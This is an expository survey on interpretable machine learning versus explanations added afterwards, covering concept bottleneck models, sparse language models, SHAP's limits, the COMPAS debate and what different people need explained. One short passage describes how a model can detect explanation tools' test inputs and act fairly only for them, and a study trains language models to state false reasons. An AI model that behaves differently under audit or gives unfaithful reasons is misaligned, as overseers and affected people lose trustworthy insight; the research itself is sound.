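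Suppose a clinic grades arthritis in knee x-rays using two concepts, bone spurs with a weight of 2 and a narrowed joint with a weight of 3. The encoder gives 0.9 for spurs and 0.1 for narrowing, so the grade is 1.8 + 0.3 = 2.1. A doctor who sees that the joint is narrow changes the 0.1 to 1, and the grade rises to 4.8. With an ordinary network, the doctor could only accept or reject the final grade. To build the concept-based model, the clinic has to decide which concepts matter and get people to label them in the training images. The way the encoder detects a spur is still opaque.

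The doctor's correction makes sense only if the "narrowed joint" score means what its name suggests. During training, however, the encoder can learn to store other useful information in that score, so that 0.82 and 0.87 indicate different things about the rest of the image. Researchers call this leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a model that predicts someone is male by encoding the name of a basketball team in the concept "young".

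Leakage is hard to notice because it doesn't lower the model's accuracy. One test is to keep only concepts that should be irrelevant to the label. If the model still predicts the label well from them, their values must contain information beyond the concepts they represent.

*Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares four designs on leakage, which is how much more a model's predicted concepts reveal about the label than the true concepts do. A standard concept bottleneck model scored 0.052. A concept embedding model, which gives each concept a richer representation to recover accuracy, scored 0.098, and a probabilistic version scored 0.108. The fourth design scored only 0.002 because it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts, so a low leakage score doesn't prove that the concepts explain the label. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the two highest scores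 could easily swap order.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a partial remedy for leakage, which is to round each concept's score to yes or no before predicting the label. The label predictor then can't use the difference between a score of 0.82 and one of 0.87. Some leakage remains, according to *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025).

Another approach is to treat the list of concepts as incomplete and let the label predictor also use other information directly from the image. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that restricting a concept-based model to its concepts alone can substantially reduce accuracy. Rudin and colleagues count concept bottleneck models among the designs that lose no accuracy, but this probably holds only when the concepts cover nearly everything relevant. They might for arthritis,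 but telling 200 bird species apart requires a much longer list.

### Predicting star ratings from reviews

Text is a less extreme case than images because single words carry meaning. Atrey, Brundage and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off*, compared readable and opaque models on 40,000 Amazon reviews, 10,000 from each of four product categories. The models predicted each review's star rating from its text. Ratings from one to five were equally common, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

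The most readable model was VADER, which scores text using a list of words and some rules. Logistic regression gives each word a weight and adds up the weights. The most opaque model was BERT, a language model already trained to rate product reviews. The table shows accuracy when the trained models received each word weighted by how distinctive it is. The last row adds BERT's rating as another feature.

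| Model | Phones | Office products | Automotive | Video games | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VADER | 28.8% | 31.9% | 27.9% | 24.9% | 28.4% |
| Logistic regression | 48.1% | 53.8% | 49.9% | 50.2% | 50.5% |
| Small neural network | 48.8% | 54.6% | 48.1% | 51.6% | 50.8% |
| BERT | 53.8% | 55.8% | 55.1% | 53.5% | 54.6% |
| Logistic regression with BERT's rating | 53.7% | 59.0% | 54.6% | 54.3% | 55.4% |

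Atrey and colleagues conclude that accuracy generally rises as interpretability falls, with exceptions. Comparing VADER with BERT exaggerates this trend, because VADER's developers designed it for social media, while the version of BERT tested had been trained on product reviews. Logistic regression is a fairer test of what an interpretable model can do. Its accuracy was close to the small neural network's and about 4 percentage points below BERT's, which means 41 more wrong ratings per 1,000 reviews. At least for office products, many of the wrong ratings were off by only one star.

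BERT was the only language model in the study, and it is tiny by 2026 standards. A current model might widen the gap, although star ratings are noisy, since two people can write the same words and give different stars. The study's task can also be done fairly well by counting words, unlike a task such as summarising a contract.

### Making only the last step readable

The best average in the table came from using an opaque model to supply a feature and a readable model to make the decision. Adding BERT's rating to the words raised logistic regression's accuracy by about 5 points. But when Atrey and colleagues added the same rating to naive Bayes, its accuracy on phone reviews fell from 44.0% to 37.9%.

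A reader of the combined model can see how much weight it gives to BERT's rating and how much to words such as "refund", but not how BERT arrived at the rating. If the rating has most of the weight, most of the prediction comes from a number that nobody can trace. Atrey and colleagues devised a score for how hard a model is to understand, based partly on the opinions of 20 experts. They add up the scores of a model's parts, so the combined model scores 1.72 and BERT alone scores 1.00. Adding the scores seems reasonable for someone who wants to follow the whole calculation, but it ignores the benefit to someone who only wants to know how much the words mattered.

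The same arrangement works for images. *From Image Latent Space to Fuzzy Rules* (2026) describes readable rules built on features from a large, unchanged network for images of the digestive tract. The rules are fuzzy, meaning a condition can be partly true. The researchers compared their rules only with other classifiers that use the same features. This comparison shows how much accuracy is lost by making the last step readable, but not whether retraining the whole network would be more accurate. Carretero and colleagues add that an explanation built on an unchanged network is only as good as the features the network already has.

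How much a person gains from an interpretable model depends largely on whether its features have meanings the person can check. For example, an insurer might use a language model to read accident reports and fill in a table with columns such as "injury reported" and "days until claim". A short rule list then approves claims or refers them to staff. Nobody can follow how the language model read a report, but a clerk can compare each entry with the report and correct it. If the language model instead produced 500 unnamed numbers, the clerk could not check them against the report, even though the rule list would be just as short.

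An opaque model can also write the readable model. The lender in the earlier example could ask a language model to draft a scorecard or a short program, test it on past loans, and then use only the scorecard for decisions, so an applicant could still redo the sum. The lender wouldn't know why the language model proposed those features and points, but could judge them by testing the card. This could help organisations that have nobody able to build a good interpretable model, but it only works where a short program can do the task. No short program can find tumours in x-rays, and a program of 50,000 lines would be as hard to follow as a very deep decision tree.

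### Language models with named concepts

None of these arrangements makes a general-purpose language model interpretable. The most ambitious attempt so far is Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from the company Guide Labs. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) built a concept bottleneck into the model and trained it on 1.35 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), as they report in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*.

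To build a list of concepts, the team first had a language model tag millions of passages, then grouped the nearly 14 million different tags into 33,732 concepts, ranging from broad topics to tones such as sarcasm. A second, smaller model labelled the whole training text with these concepts.

In an ordinary language model, the last layer turns a long list of numbers into a score for every possible token. Steerling-8B first splits that list into three parts, so the score for a token y is an exact sum:

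score(y) = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder.

The unnamed concepts are patterns that the model learned without labels, and they outnumber the named ones about three to one. If the word "goal" scores 7, a user might see that 4 points came from a football concept, 2 from unnamed concepts and 1 from the remainder. Developers can strengthen or weaken a concept to change what the model writes. In the team's tests, this worked about as well as describing the concept in the prompt.

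Concepts accounted for about 88% of the scores before the team trained the model to follow instructions. This figure includes unnamed concepts, so people can't put a name to all of that 88%. The names are decent but imperfect. Nine people looked at lists of words typical of 100 of the concepts, and they rated the words a recognisable concept 55% of the time and incoherent or noisy 17% of the time. In a second test, people rated the automatic names slightly higher than names written by other people.

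The remainder resembles the bypass in image models and matters for the same reason. When the team removed it from a smaller test model, accuracy on a benchmark of everyday situations dropped from about 36% to 31%.

Madsen and colleagues also compared Steerling-8B with ordinary models of similar size. The first column of the table gives average scores on seven benchmarks for the basic models. The second gives averages on six benchmarks for the versions trained to follow instructions.

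| Model | Basic version | Instruction-following version |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not given |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The basic Steerling-8B scores about 6 points below the other models' average, which Madsen and colleagues reasonably call competitive, since developers trained the others with 2 to 16 times as much computation. The instruction-following version, which is closer to what most people use, trails by about 12 points, or a quarter. It is unclear how much the concepts contribute to these gaps. The team trained matched models with and without concepts only at smaller sizes, where the concepts had a small effect that did not grow with scale. The team attributes some of Steerling-8B's early weaknesses to other choices, such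 as including too little mathematics and code in the training text.

The extra parts themselves add little to the size of a large model. They make up about 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters, and with the same list of concepts they would make up under 1% of the parameters in the largest models. In very small models they take up a much larger share. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) describes a miniature Steerling with 6.07 million parameters, compared with 4.21 million for the same model without concepts.

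Madsen and colleagues do not claim that people can understand the whole model. Someone can see that a football concept raised the score for "goal", but the layers that activated the concept are as opaque as those in any other language model. Seeing which concept raised a score is still more reliable than asking an ordinary model for its reasons, because nothing in an ordinary model's training requires the reasons it gives to match its computation.

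### Language models with few connections

OpenAI researchers have tried to make the inner layers readable as well. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights (the connections between units) to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then removed as many units as they could while keeping the model accurate. The part that remained, called the circuit for that task, was about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with similar overall performance.

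One task was to close a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 units and 9 connections. One unit detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double ones. A later part of the network finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text.

Understanding a circuit also let the researchers predict a mistake they hadn't been looking for. Another circuit counts how deeply lists are nested by averaging over the preceding text, so a very long list should dilute the count. The model did fail on long lists, as did ordinary models of similar ability, which is good evidence that the researchers had understood the mechanism. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that people can also explain many of the remaining weights individually, which is not true of ordinary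 models.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability, both to train and to use. Gao and colleagues have had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable, and they needed about a day to study each circuit by hand. They think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones, but hope to reach the level of GPT-3, a model from 2020.

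### How far the advice applies at the end of 2026

Replacing an opaque model with one that is at least partly interpretable is practical for many narrow tasks, even with images and text. A clinic that grades knee images can try a concept bottleneck model, and a shop that sorts reviews can start with logistic regression. For a general-purpose assistant, this option is mostly unavailable. Steerling-8B is the closest substitute, but people can follow only its last step, and it is far less capable than the leading models. *From Found to Designed* (2026) observes that researchers still mostly look for concepts in mainstream language models after training instead of designing them in.

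A deployer can often do without an interpretable general-purpose model by giving the model a smaller role. The insurer's language model, for example, fills in a table, and the rule list determines the decision. Rudin and colleagues also accept that interpretability is probably unnecessary where people can check or change the result afterwards, as when a program outlines the chambers of the heart on a scan. Many everyday uses of language models are similar, because a person can test the code or edit the letter that the model writes.

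Cases are difficult when the stakes are high, the task is too open-ended for a rule list, and the user can't easily check the answer, such as when a patient asks a chatbot whether a new symptom is dangerous. No interpretable model can yet replace the chatbot there, so its deployer has to rely on testing, explanations added afterwards and human review, or not offer the service.

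## Whether an explanation added afterwards can replace an interpretable model

The evidence supports replacing an interpretable model with an opaque model and a post-hoc explanation when a person has a specific question that can be answered by running the model again, but it doesn't support the broader claim that the explanation shows how the model works. For many image and language tasks, deployers have to use an opaque model and explain it afterwards. Some people favor doing the same with tabular data because they think it is as good as using an interpretable model and avoids any loss of accuracy.

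### The fidelity argument

Rudin argues that a perfect explanation would make the opaque model unnecessary, so an explanation added afterwards must differ from the model somewhere. Rudin's example is an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time and is therefore wrong 10% of the time. If a lender trains a short decision tree to imitate its boosted trees, and the two agree on 9,000 of 10,000 applicants, the short tree misdescribes the other 1,000 decisions. Rudin concludes that people who can't know whether an explanation is correct can trust neither the explanation nor the model.

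The lender can at least identify the 1,000 by comparing the two outputs for each applicant. It could then withhold their explanations, but that would leave a tenth of its applicants without one. The other 9,000 are a harder problem, because the tree may reach the same decision as the boosted trees for different reasons.

Rudin's statement that explanations "must be wrong" is too strong for explanations that aren't meant to imitate the whole model. In the earlier loan example, the lender told an applicant that an income of £40,000 would have led to approval. This counterfactual was true of the model, but it couldn't replace the model because it left out most of what the model does.

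### ProPublica's model of COMPAS

The dispute about COMPAS, a secret tool for predicting reoffending, shows how one model can match another's outputs without revealing the other model's reasons. In *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica tested the tool for racial bias by fitting a logistic regression to data on 6,172 defendants in Broward County. The regression used each defendant's race, sex, age, prior offences, type of charge and any later reoffending to predict whether COMPAS had rated them above "low" risk. With the other factors equal, Black defendants were 45% more likely to receive such a rating.

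Rudin argues that this doesn't show that COMPAS uses race. Race is correlated with age and criminal history in these data, so a model could imitate COMPAS by using race even if COMPAS itself used only the other two. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) tested this in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*. They estimated how the COMPAS score falls with age, subtracted that part, and trained four types of model to predict the rest, with and without race as a feature. The typical error of the boosted trees was 0.506 with race and 0.520 without it, and the differences for the other types were similarly small. Someone who saw only the outputs could therefore build a good imitation of COMPAS with or without race.

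Rudin and colleagues also criticise ProPublica for assuming that the score changes linearly with age. ProPublica's regression actually used three age bands, but these cause a similar problem. The regression treats everyone aged 25 to 45 alike, although Rudin and colleagues estimate that the score drops by about 0.8 over those years. If the Black defendants in that band were younger on average, the regression would attribute part of the age effect to race.

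The objection doesn't rule out that COMPAS depends on race, however. Every type of model imitated COMPAS slightly better when race was added. The COMPAS questionnaire also includes questions that could stand in for race, such as how hard it is to find a job above the minimum wage. Rudin and colleagues acknowledge that only the designers of COMPAS could verify their reconstruction of it.

ProPublica also compared COMPAS ratings with whether defendants reoffended, which requires neither the regression nor any claim about which features COMPAS uses. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. Rudin and colleagues reply that a model using only age is just as unfair by this measure.

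Rudin suggests calling models like ProPublica's regression "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. This is sensible because the regression is a useful summary of how ratings differ between groups, but finding out why they differ would require the formula.

### What feature attributions leave open

SHAP avoids part of this problem because it runs the opaque model itself instead of training an imitation. But Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that people still can't reliably infer from SHAP how the output would change if a feature changed. Their result covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its shares add up to the output minus the average output, as SHAP's do. It is linear if, for any model that adds up one curve per feature, each feature's share depends only on that feature's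 own curve.

Suppose a lender's model adds an income curve to a curve for missed payments. The two properties then require the income share to equal the income curve's height at the applicant's income minus its average height. If the share is 7 percentage points, the applicant learns that this income gives a higher estimated risk than average, but not which way the curve slopes there. The curve might fall as soon as income rises, or climb for another £3,000 first. A share of zero doesn't show the slope either, because a steep curve can cross its average at the applicant's income.

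Bilodeau and colleagues show that no method of guessing the direction from the shares is guaranteed to beat a coin toss for reasonably flexible models, such as most neural networks. Researchers still infer effects from shares, as when one team studying clinical trials took shares near zero to mean that certain entry requirements had no effect on patients' survival.

The proof concerns the worst case and doesn't apply to simple models, such as linear ones, where attributions do reveal the direction. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures in experiments on eight standard datasets. They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times. The lender could rerun the applicant's file with £1,000 more income, then £2,000 and so on, and report the results.

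This answers the applicant's question exactly, if someone with access to the model is willing to do it. It can't give an overview of the model, because trying 20 values for each feature takes 8,000 runs with three features and about 10 trillion with ten.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) examines whether an explanation of one case reveals anything about other cases. Suppose a loan applicant lists every model the lender might be using, and the lender's decision rules out some of them. Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative if it further narrows down the outputs the remaining models could give for a random sample of other people.

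If the model could be a decision tree of any depth, a SHAP explanation isn't informative in this sense, because one can always alter the tree in tiny regions so that it gives the same shares for this applicant but any outputs at all for the people in the sample. Adding any number of further explanations doesn't help. The result holds even for GAMs if their curves can be arbitrarily jagged, although someone with the GAM itself can look at the curves, which isn't possible with only the SHAP shares.

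An ordinary counterfactual only establishes the decision for one imaginary applicant, so it isn't informative. The closest possible counterfactual is informative because everyone nearer to the real applicant must receive the original decision, but the usual search methods don't guarantee finding it.

Explanations become informative when the recipient knows that the model is simple, for example that a decision tree has limited depth, but the gain can still be negligible. In Günther and colleagues' proof, the recipient learns about only one more of the tree's end points from a counterfactual, and a tree 20 questions deep can have over a million. The proof covers only conclusions that are certain and doesn't measure how much information an explanation contains. People often reason well from what is merely likely, so the proof doesn't show that explanations are useless. Günther and colleagues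 consider them helpful for exploring data and finding bugs, but see a problem where recipients need to rely on them, as in legal disputes.

Equally accurate models can rely on different features, as the credit data showed, especially when two features such as income and savings are closely correlated. If a ranking of features by importance stays the same across two such models, it must be wrong about one of them or leave the correlated pair unranked. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) includes a computer-checked proof that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete in this situation. Interpretable models have the same instability, because two equally good scorecards could assign their points differently, but anyone reading a scorecard can see which feature that card uses.

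These problems can arise even when a company is honest, but a dishonest company can make the explanations more misleading. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed how to manipulate both methods. LIME and SHAP test a model on artificial cases, so a company can build a model that detects those cases and gives unbiased results for them while discriminating against real people.

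### False understanding and useful approximations

In *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), Babic, Gerke and colleagues warn that post-hoc explanations can give people "ersatz understanding", a false impression that they understand a model. An explanation may not give the real reasons for the model's output, and a doctor can't know in advance whether the explanation for the next patient will make sense. Two nearly identical images may also receive conflicting explanations.

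A saliency map is meant to explain an output by highlighting the pixels that affect it. Rudin shows two nearly identical maps for one photograph, one for the label "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute". A user who saw only the husky map might think the network had recognised the dog for good reasons.

Babic and colleagues argue their case without measuring how often explanations mislead doctors. They accept that researchers can use post-hoc explanations to generate hypotheses to test. They want regulators to put more weight on well-designed clinical trials, at least for some higher-risk devices, instead of requiring explanations. They also suggest letting users vary the inputs and see how the output changes, which resembles Bilodeau and colleagues' remedy. But for decisions such as who receives one of a limited number of dialysis machines, they recommend an interpretable model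 even if it is less accurate, because people should know in advance how the hospital will choose.

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring, 2025) accepts that these explanations only approximate the model, but argues they can still help in three ways.

They first claim that explanations improve functional understanding, the ability to predict how a model will behave. They cite an experiment by Wang and Yin in which explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change when its inputs changed. They also point out that scientists learn from idealised models that are literally false. Similarly, a metro map distorts distances but still gets passengers to the right station. This is a convincing case that explanations can improve functional understanding. But passengers know that the distances on the map are wrong, whereas a doctor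 often cannot tell which part of an explanation to ignore.

The second claim is that explanations can make doctors and AI more accurate together. In a study by Senoner and colleagues, radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions when the AI system came with saliency maps. They were more likely to follow the system when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. This shows that explanations sometimes help, but Hatherley and colleagues also cite studies in which explanations made joint performance worse, and they say researchers still need to find out when each happens. Senoner and colleagues compared the same system with and without maps, so their study can't show whether an interpretable model would have helped more.

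The third claim, that explanations help clinicians justify their decisions, is the weakest. Hatherley and colleagues would combine a post-hoc explanation with information about how the developers built and tested the system, and most of the justification seems to come from that information. A saliency map can help by drawing a radiologist's attention to a visible lesion, but then the lesion justifies the diagnosis, even if the network reacted to something else.

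Hatherley and colleagues recognise a related problem in a footnote about a manager who rejects a proposal. The manager blames the budget but is really worried about losing influence. A lack of money might be a good justification, but finding the money wouldn't change the decision. A patient or loan applicant who acts on an inaccurate explanation could likewise find that the decision stays the same.

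Oh's *Position* (2024) goes further and gives post-hoc explanations and interpretable models equal weight as sources of knowledge. That seems too generous to post-hoc explanations, because someone reading a scorecard is reading the model that made the decision and doesn't have to wonder whether an explanation matches it.

### Turning explanations into predictors

*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026) appears to provide strong evidence for the defence. Selbæk and Hammer reason that if an explanation describes how a model uses its features, people should be able to rebuild the model's predictions from it. They tested this on 13 real datasets with four types of opaque model.

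For SHAP, they calculated the shares for a sample of training cases. For each feature, they sorted the cases into 20 groups by the feature's value and averaged the shares in each group to get a curve. To predict a new case, they read the share for each of its feature values off that feature's curve and added up the shares. They adjusted only the overall level, so any success had to come from the explanation. They treated LIME similarly, and also used partial dependence curves, which show a model's average output as one feature varies.

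The first column of results shows how well each predictor ranked real outcomes in the classification datasets. The second shows how much of the variation in the opaque models' outputs each predictor reproduced across all the datasets.

| Predictor | AUC on real outcomes | Variation in the opaque models' outputs reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque models, average of four types | 0.917 | 100% |
| GAM trained on the outcomes | 0.900 | not given |
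| SHAP curves | 0.895 | 80% |
| Partial dependence curves | 0.890 | 70% |
| Linear model | 0.883 | not given |
| LIME curves | 0.845 | 54% |

Selbæk and Hammer say their results are some evidence against Rudin's position but don't settle the debate. The opaque models were more accurate than the GAM, and the SHAP curves contained almost as much predictive information as the GAM. Someone deploying an opaque model could therefore keep the extra accuracy and lose little of what a GAM would have shown.

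However, an AUC of 0.895 on real outcomes doesn't measure fidelity, because a predictor can predict outcomes well without matching the opaque model. The linear model reached 0.883 with no information about the opaque models. The SHAP curves closed only about a third of the gap in AUC between the linear model and the opaque ones.

The second column is a better measure of fidelity, and there the SHAP curves missed a fifth of the variation. The test measures whether a feature's effects, averaged over some people, carry over to others, as they must if the curves are to show how the model works in general. SHAP's arithmetic isn't at fault, since the shares for any one person always add up to the model's output for that person.

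The missing part also matters more than its size suggests. Selbæk and Hammer attribute the remaining gap between the additive predictors and the opaque models to interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another. Curves for single features can't show interactions, so the explanation leaves out what made the opaque model more accurate than the GAM. If there were no important interactions, the deployer could probably use the GAM and lose nothing. This makes Rudin's argument more precise, at least for explanations that add up single features. An explanation that included pairs of features might do better, but so might an EBM, and the study tested neither.

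Averages can also hide serious failures. Selbæk and Hammer excluded one dataset because the partial dependence curves for one model were far worse than guessing the model's average output, and including that result would have dominated the others. A deployer also cannot rely on every published measure of explanation quality. When the researchers deliberately damaged explanations, two common measures that reward concentration on a few features rated the damaged version better about two times in three.

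### Reasons that language models give

A language model can generate a plausible reason for its answer even if that reason had no effect on the answer. The problem of fidelity therefore remains, though users may think these reasons make a separate explanation method unnecessary.

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, studied this using models whose true rules they knew. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten named facts. Each model learned a hidden decision tree one to four questions deep. They trained some models to state the true rule, some to state a false rule based on entirely different facts, and some to give no reasons.

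Another AI system then saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict the rest. When the stated reasons were true, reading them raised its accuracy from 73.0% to 81.8%. When they were false, its accuracy fell from 75.0% to 73.1%. The loss was probably small because the system could check the stated rule against ten real decisions, whereas a patient who asks a chatbot one question has nothing to check the reason against.

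Zhong and colleagues also tried tools that inspect a model's internal calculations. Only methods that trace how strongly each input affects the output reliably helped, and the best of them raised accuracy to 78.7% for the models with false reasons. Tools that look for recognisable concepts or trace circuits gave almost no benefit. For the deepest trees, every method scored about 57% to 61%, not far above guessing. The models were tiny and their rules artificial, so the exact figures may not apply to current chatbots. But finding a short rule based on ten labelled facts should be easier than finding out why a large model gave certain medical advice.

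Nobody knows the true rule inside an ordinary language model, so researchers test the model's explanations by changing its input. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) gives the example of a model judging the sentence "Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report", to which the tester adds the word "secretly". A faithful explanation should mention the secrecy if the added word changes the model's judgement, and leave it out if it doesn't. The test covers only the factors the tester thinks to try.

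Another approach is to ask a model which change to the input would reverse its answer, and then test whether it does. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that each doubling in model size went with a rise of 12 percentage points in the share of changes that worked. That trend can't continue for long, because a model that succeeds half the time would reach 100% after little more than four doublings. A model may also correctly identify what would change its answer without being able to fully explain how it reached that answer.

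*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing tests of this kind don't suit language models. A model can give different answers to the same question, and removing a comma can change its output. An explanation that ignored the comma would fail the test, even though mentioning it would hardly help anyone.

Repeating the test deals with some of this randomness. Suppose a language model rejects a job applicant and gives the lack of a degree as its reason. The recruiter can run the application 100 times unchanged and 100 times with a degree added. If the model rejects it 90 times without the degree and 30 times with it, the degree clearly matters. If the model still rejects it 85 times with the degree, the stated reason explains very little, and the recruiter still has to find out why the model rejects the application.

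## What different people need explained

Whether an opaque model with an explanation added afterwards is good enough depends on what people want to know. A recruiter can find out whether a degree matters by rerunning one application with the degree changed, but a regulator can't use that test to find out whether the model treats everyone fairly. An explanation need is a question someone needs answered to do something specific, such as fix a fault, follow advice or dispute a refusal. Researchers have interviewed people including designers, doctors, patients, job-seekers and bank supervisors to find these questions.

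### Questions, goals and roles

In *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) compiled a "question bank", a list of questions that existing explanation methods can answer. It has nine types of question, shown here with examples for a loan.

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Input | What data did the lender train the model on? |
| Output | What does the score mean, and what does the lender do with it? |
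| Performance | How often is the model wrong? |
| How | How does the model work overall? |
| Why | Why did it give me this score? |
| Why not | Why didn't it approve me? |
| What if | What would it do if I earned £5,000 more? |
| How to be that | What is the smallest change that would get me approved? |
| How to still be this | How far could my income fall before I lost the approval? |

They then interviewed 20 designers at IBM about what the users of their products ask. The interviews produced 170 user questions, and 124 of them fitted the nine types. Some of the others were about what a technical term meant, how the system would change over time, or how it had worked for other people.

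The designers often put "why" questions at the top, and said users ask them mainly when an output is surprising. They repeatedly ranked performance near the bottom, partly because users can't judge from an accuracy figure whether the model is good enough for their task. They mentioned only three user questions of the "what if" and "how to" types, possibly because few products could answer them, since people seldom ask for something they have never seen. The ranking also reflects what designers at one company believe about their users, so it is weak evidence of what those users would ask.

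In *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021) argue that people who need explanations should be described by what they know and what they want to achieve, rather than by roles such as developer or customer. A doctor and a patient both decide what to do about a model's diagnosis, but they know different things. Knowledge can come from formal study, practice with tools or personal experience, and it can concern machine learning, the subject of the data or society more widely. A refused loan applicant may know nothing about machine learning but know that work in their trade is seasonal, so gaps between jobs don't mean they are unreliable.

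Suresh and colleagues list goals that explanations can serve, including debugging a model, checking that it complies with rules, acting on its output, justifying that action to others and contesting a decision. Different goals can call for the same information. If a prediction is unreliable, a doctor needs to know that before following it, and a patient could use it to dispute the treatment. Suresh and colleagues built their framework from existing literature and checked it against 58 papers, so it organises needs that other researchers had reported.

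Interviews by Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI*, give good reason to sort explanation needs by purpose rather than job title. The 18 participants were professionals who had built or used AI or other autonomous systems, and all but two had worked in more than one role. People in different roles often wanted the same thing. For example, lawyers, buyers and policymakers all wanted to know a system's biases, assumptions and limits. Many participants also had to consider what other people would need explained, and they talked about this more often than about their own needs. Only about half said that they always wanted explanations or needed better ones than they got. The sample was small, and 16 of the 18 were men.

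### Debugging a model

People who look for faults in a system want to experiment with it. Several of Hoffman and colleagues' participants described "poking around", or changing an input and seeing how the output changed. One analyst would change one variable at a time, compare the results with a separate manual analysis, and refuse to use a tool that still made no sense. Trainers and policymakers asked for edge cases, which are unusual inputs near the limits of what a system can handle. Evaluators wanted to be able to call the developers when something bizarre happened.

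Most of this is possible with an opaque model if people can run it as often as they like. Explanations that don't allow further questions are less useful. One of the IBM designers described a tool for managing sales stock, where a LIME explanation might be that a pair of trousers won't sell because it is boot cut. The designer wanted to know whether the prediction would change for a skinny cut. Someone can find out by running the model again, but not from LIME's list of important features.

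However, reruns only test for faults that somebody has already thought of. Rudin's team, working on the New York power grid, found errors in their data by reading a model and noticing something wrong. Interpretable models are most useful for this kind of discovery. Suresh and colleagues point out that people who work where a system operates are often better placed than developers to recognise its errors, even if they have never trained a model.

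Not every developer wants to see the details. One participant in Hoffman and colleagues' study, who had developed and evaluated planning systems, could not recall ever needing a detailed understanding of the algorithm.

### Acting on a model's advice

People who receive advice often want to know about the world more than about the model. Another IBM designer worked on a tool that warns supply chain managers about late deliveries. A manager can do nothing about bad weather, but a quick phone call might fix a smaller problem. The manager therefore needs to know what is causing the delay, but even an interpretable model might show only a correlation.

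In medicine, the most detailed evidence comes from Kostick-Quenet, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Trust criteria for artificial intelligence in health*. They analysed 38 interviews about a planned tool to predict how patients with advanced heart failure would fare after receiving an implanted heart pump. They interviewed 18 patients, 14 physicians and 6 nurse coordinators from six American academic medical centres.

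Both patients and physicians mostly asked whether the predictions were right and where the data came from. Physicians wanted to know whether the training data covered the current type of pump, since a model trained on an older device might mislead them about a newer one. They also saw a problem with training the model only on patients who had received a pump, because the outcomes of people who declined it or didn't qualify matter just as much to the choice. Some would accept an accuracy of about 70%, while others wanted about 90%. One physician cared little about how the tool worked as long as it predicted well.

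Kostick-Quenet and colleagues conclude that developers should distinguish between explaining where a model's knowledge comes from and explaining how the model computes its output. A readable scorecard shows only how the output is computed.

The finding is only about emphasis, though, since many physicians and patients also wanted to know which facts about a patient drove the model's estimate. Physicians thought this mattered most when the estimate contradicted their own judgement, which fits the IBM designers' experience with surprising outputs. The tool was still at an early stage, and 17 of the 18 patients already had a pump, so nobody was using its advice to make a real decision.

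Other medical interviews had similar results, though people differed in how much they cared about the model itself. In *Stakeholder Criteria for Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Based Computer Perception Tools*, about 40 clinicians and developers said that trustworthy tools would need rigorous training and validation, and a clear view of the variables and criteria behind each conclusion. In *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, a senior cardiologist wanted proof that a system "works safely in our patients and in our hospital". For some patients, the people in charge mattered more than any information about the system. *Patient Perspectives on Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Powered Tools in Prostate Cancer Diagnostics* finds that patients' trust in AI depended on good past experiences with healthcare staff, and on the staff's expertise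 and accountability.

Someone who acts on advice may also have to justify it. The analyst who experimented with inputs had to brief a military commander and disliked presenting an answer without knowing where it came from. Some physicians cared little about explanations for themselves but thought they might need them to discuss risks with patients.

Sometimes the user only needs to know where to look. *Exploring Explainable AI in the Financial Sector* (Kuiper, van den Berg and colleagues, 2021) describes a Dutch bank that uses a model to flag suspicious payments and SHAP to show an investigator which features contributed most. The investigator then checks the payment. If the SHAP values are slightly wrong, the investigator may waste some time, but won't report a customer based on them alone.

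Another bank in the same study had an interpretable model but withheld the details from the staff who used it so that they couldn't game the system. The model, a logistic regression with about ten variables, rated mortgage applications red, amber or green.

### Contesting a decision

A decision subject is the person a decision is about. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) analyses submissions to an Australian consultation on AI and sets out what such a person needs to challenge the decision. They have to know that the decision was made and that they can challenge it. They also need enough information to judge whether a challenge is worthwhile, a way to lodge it, and somebody to review it. Many respondents called an explanation essential, but few detailed what it should contain.

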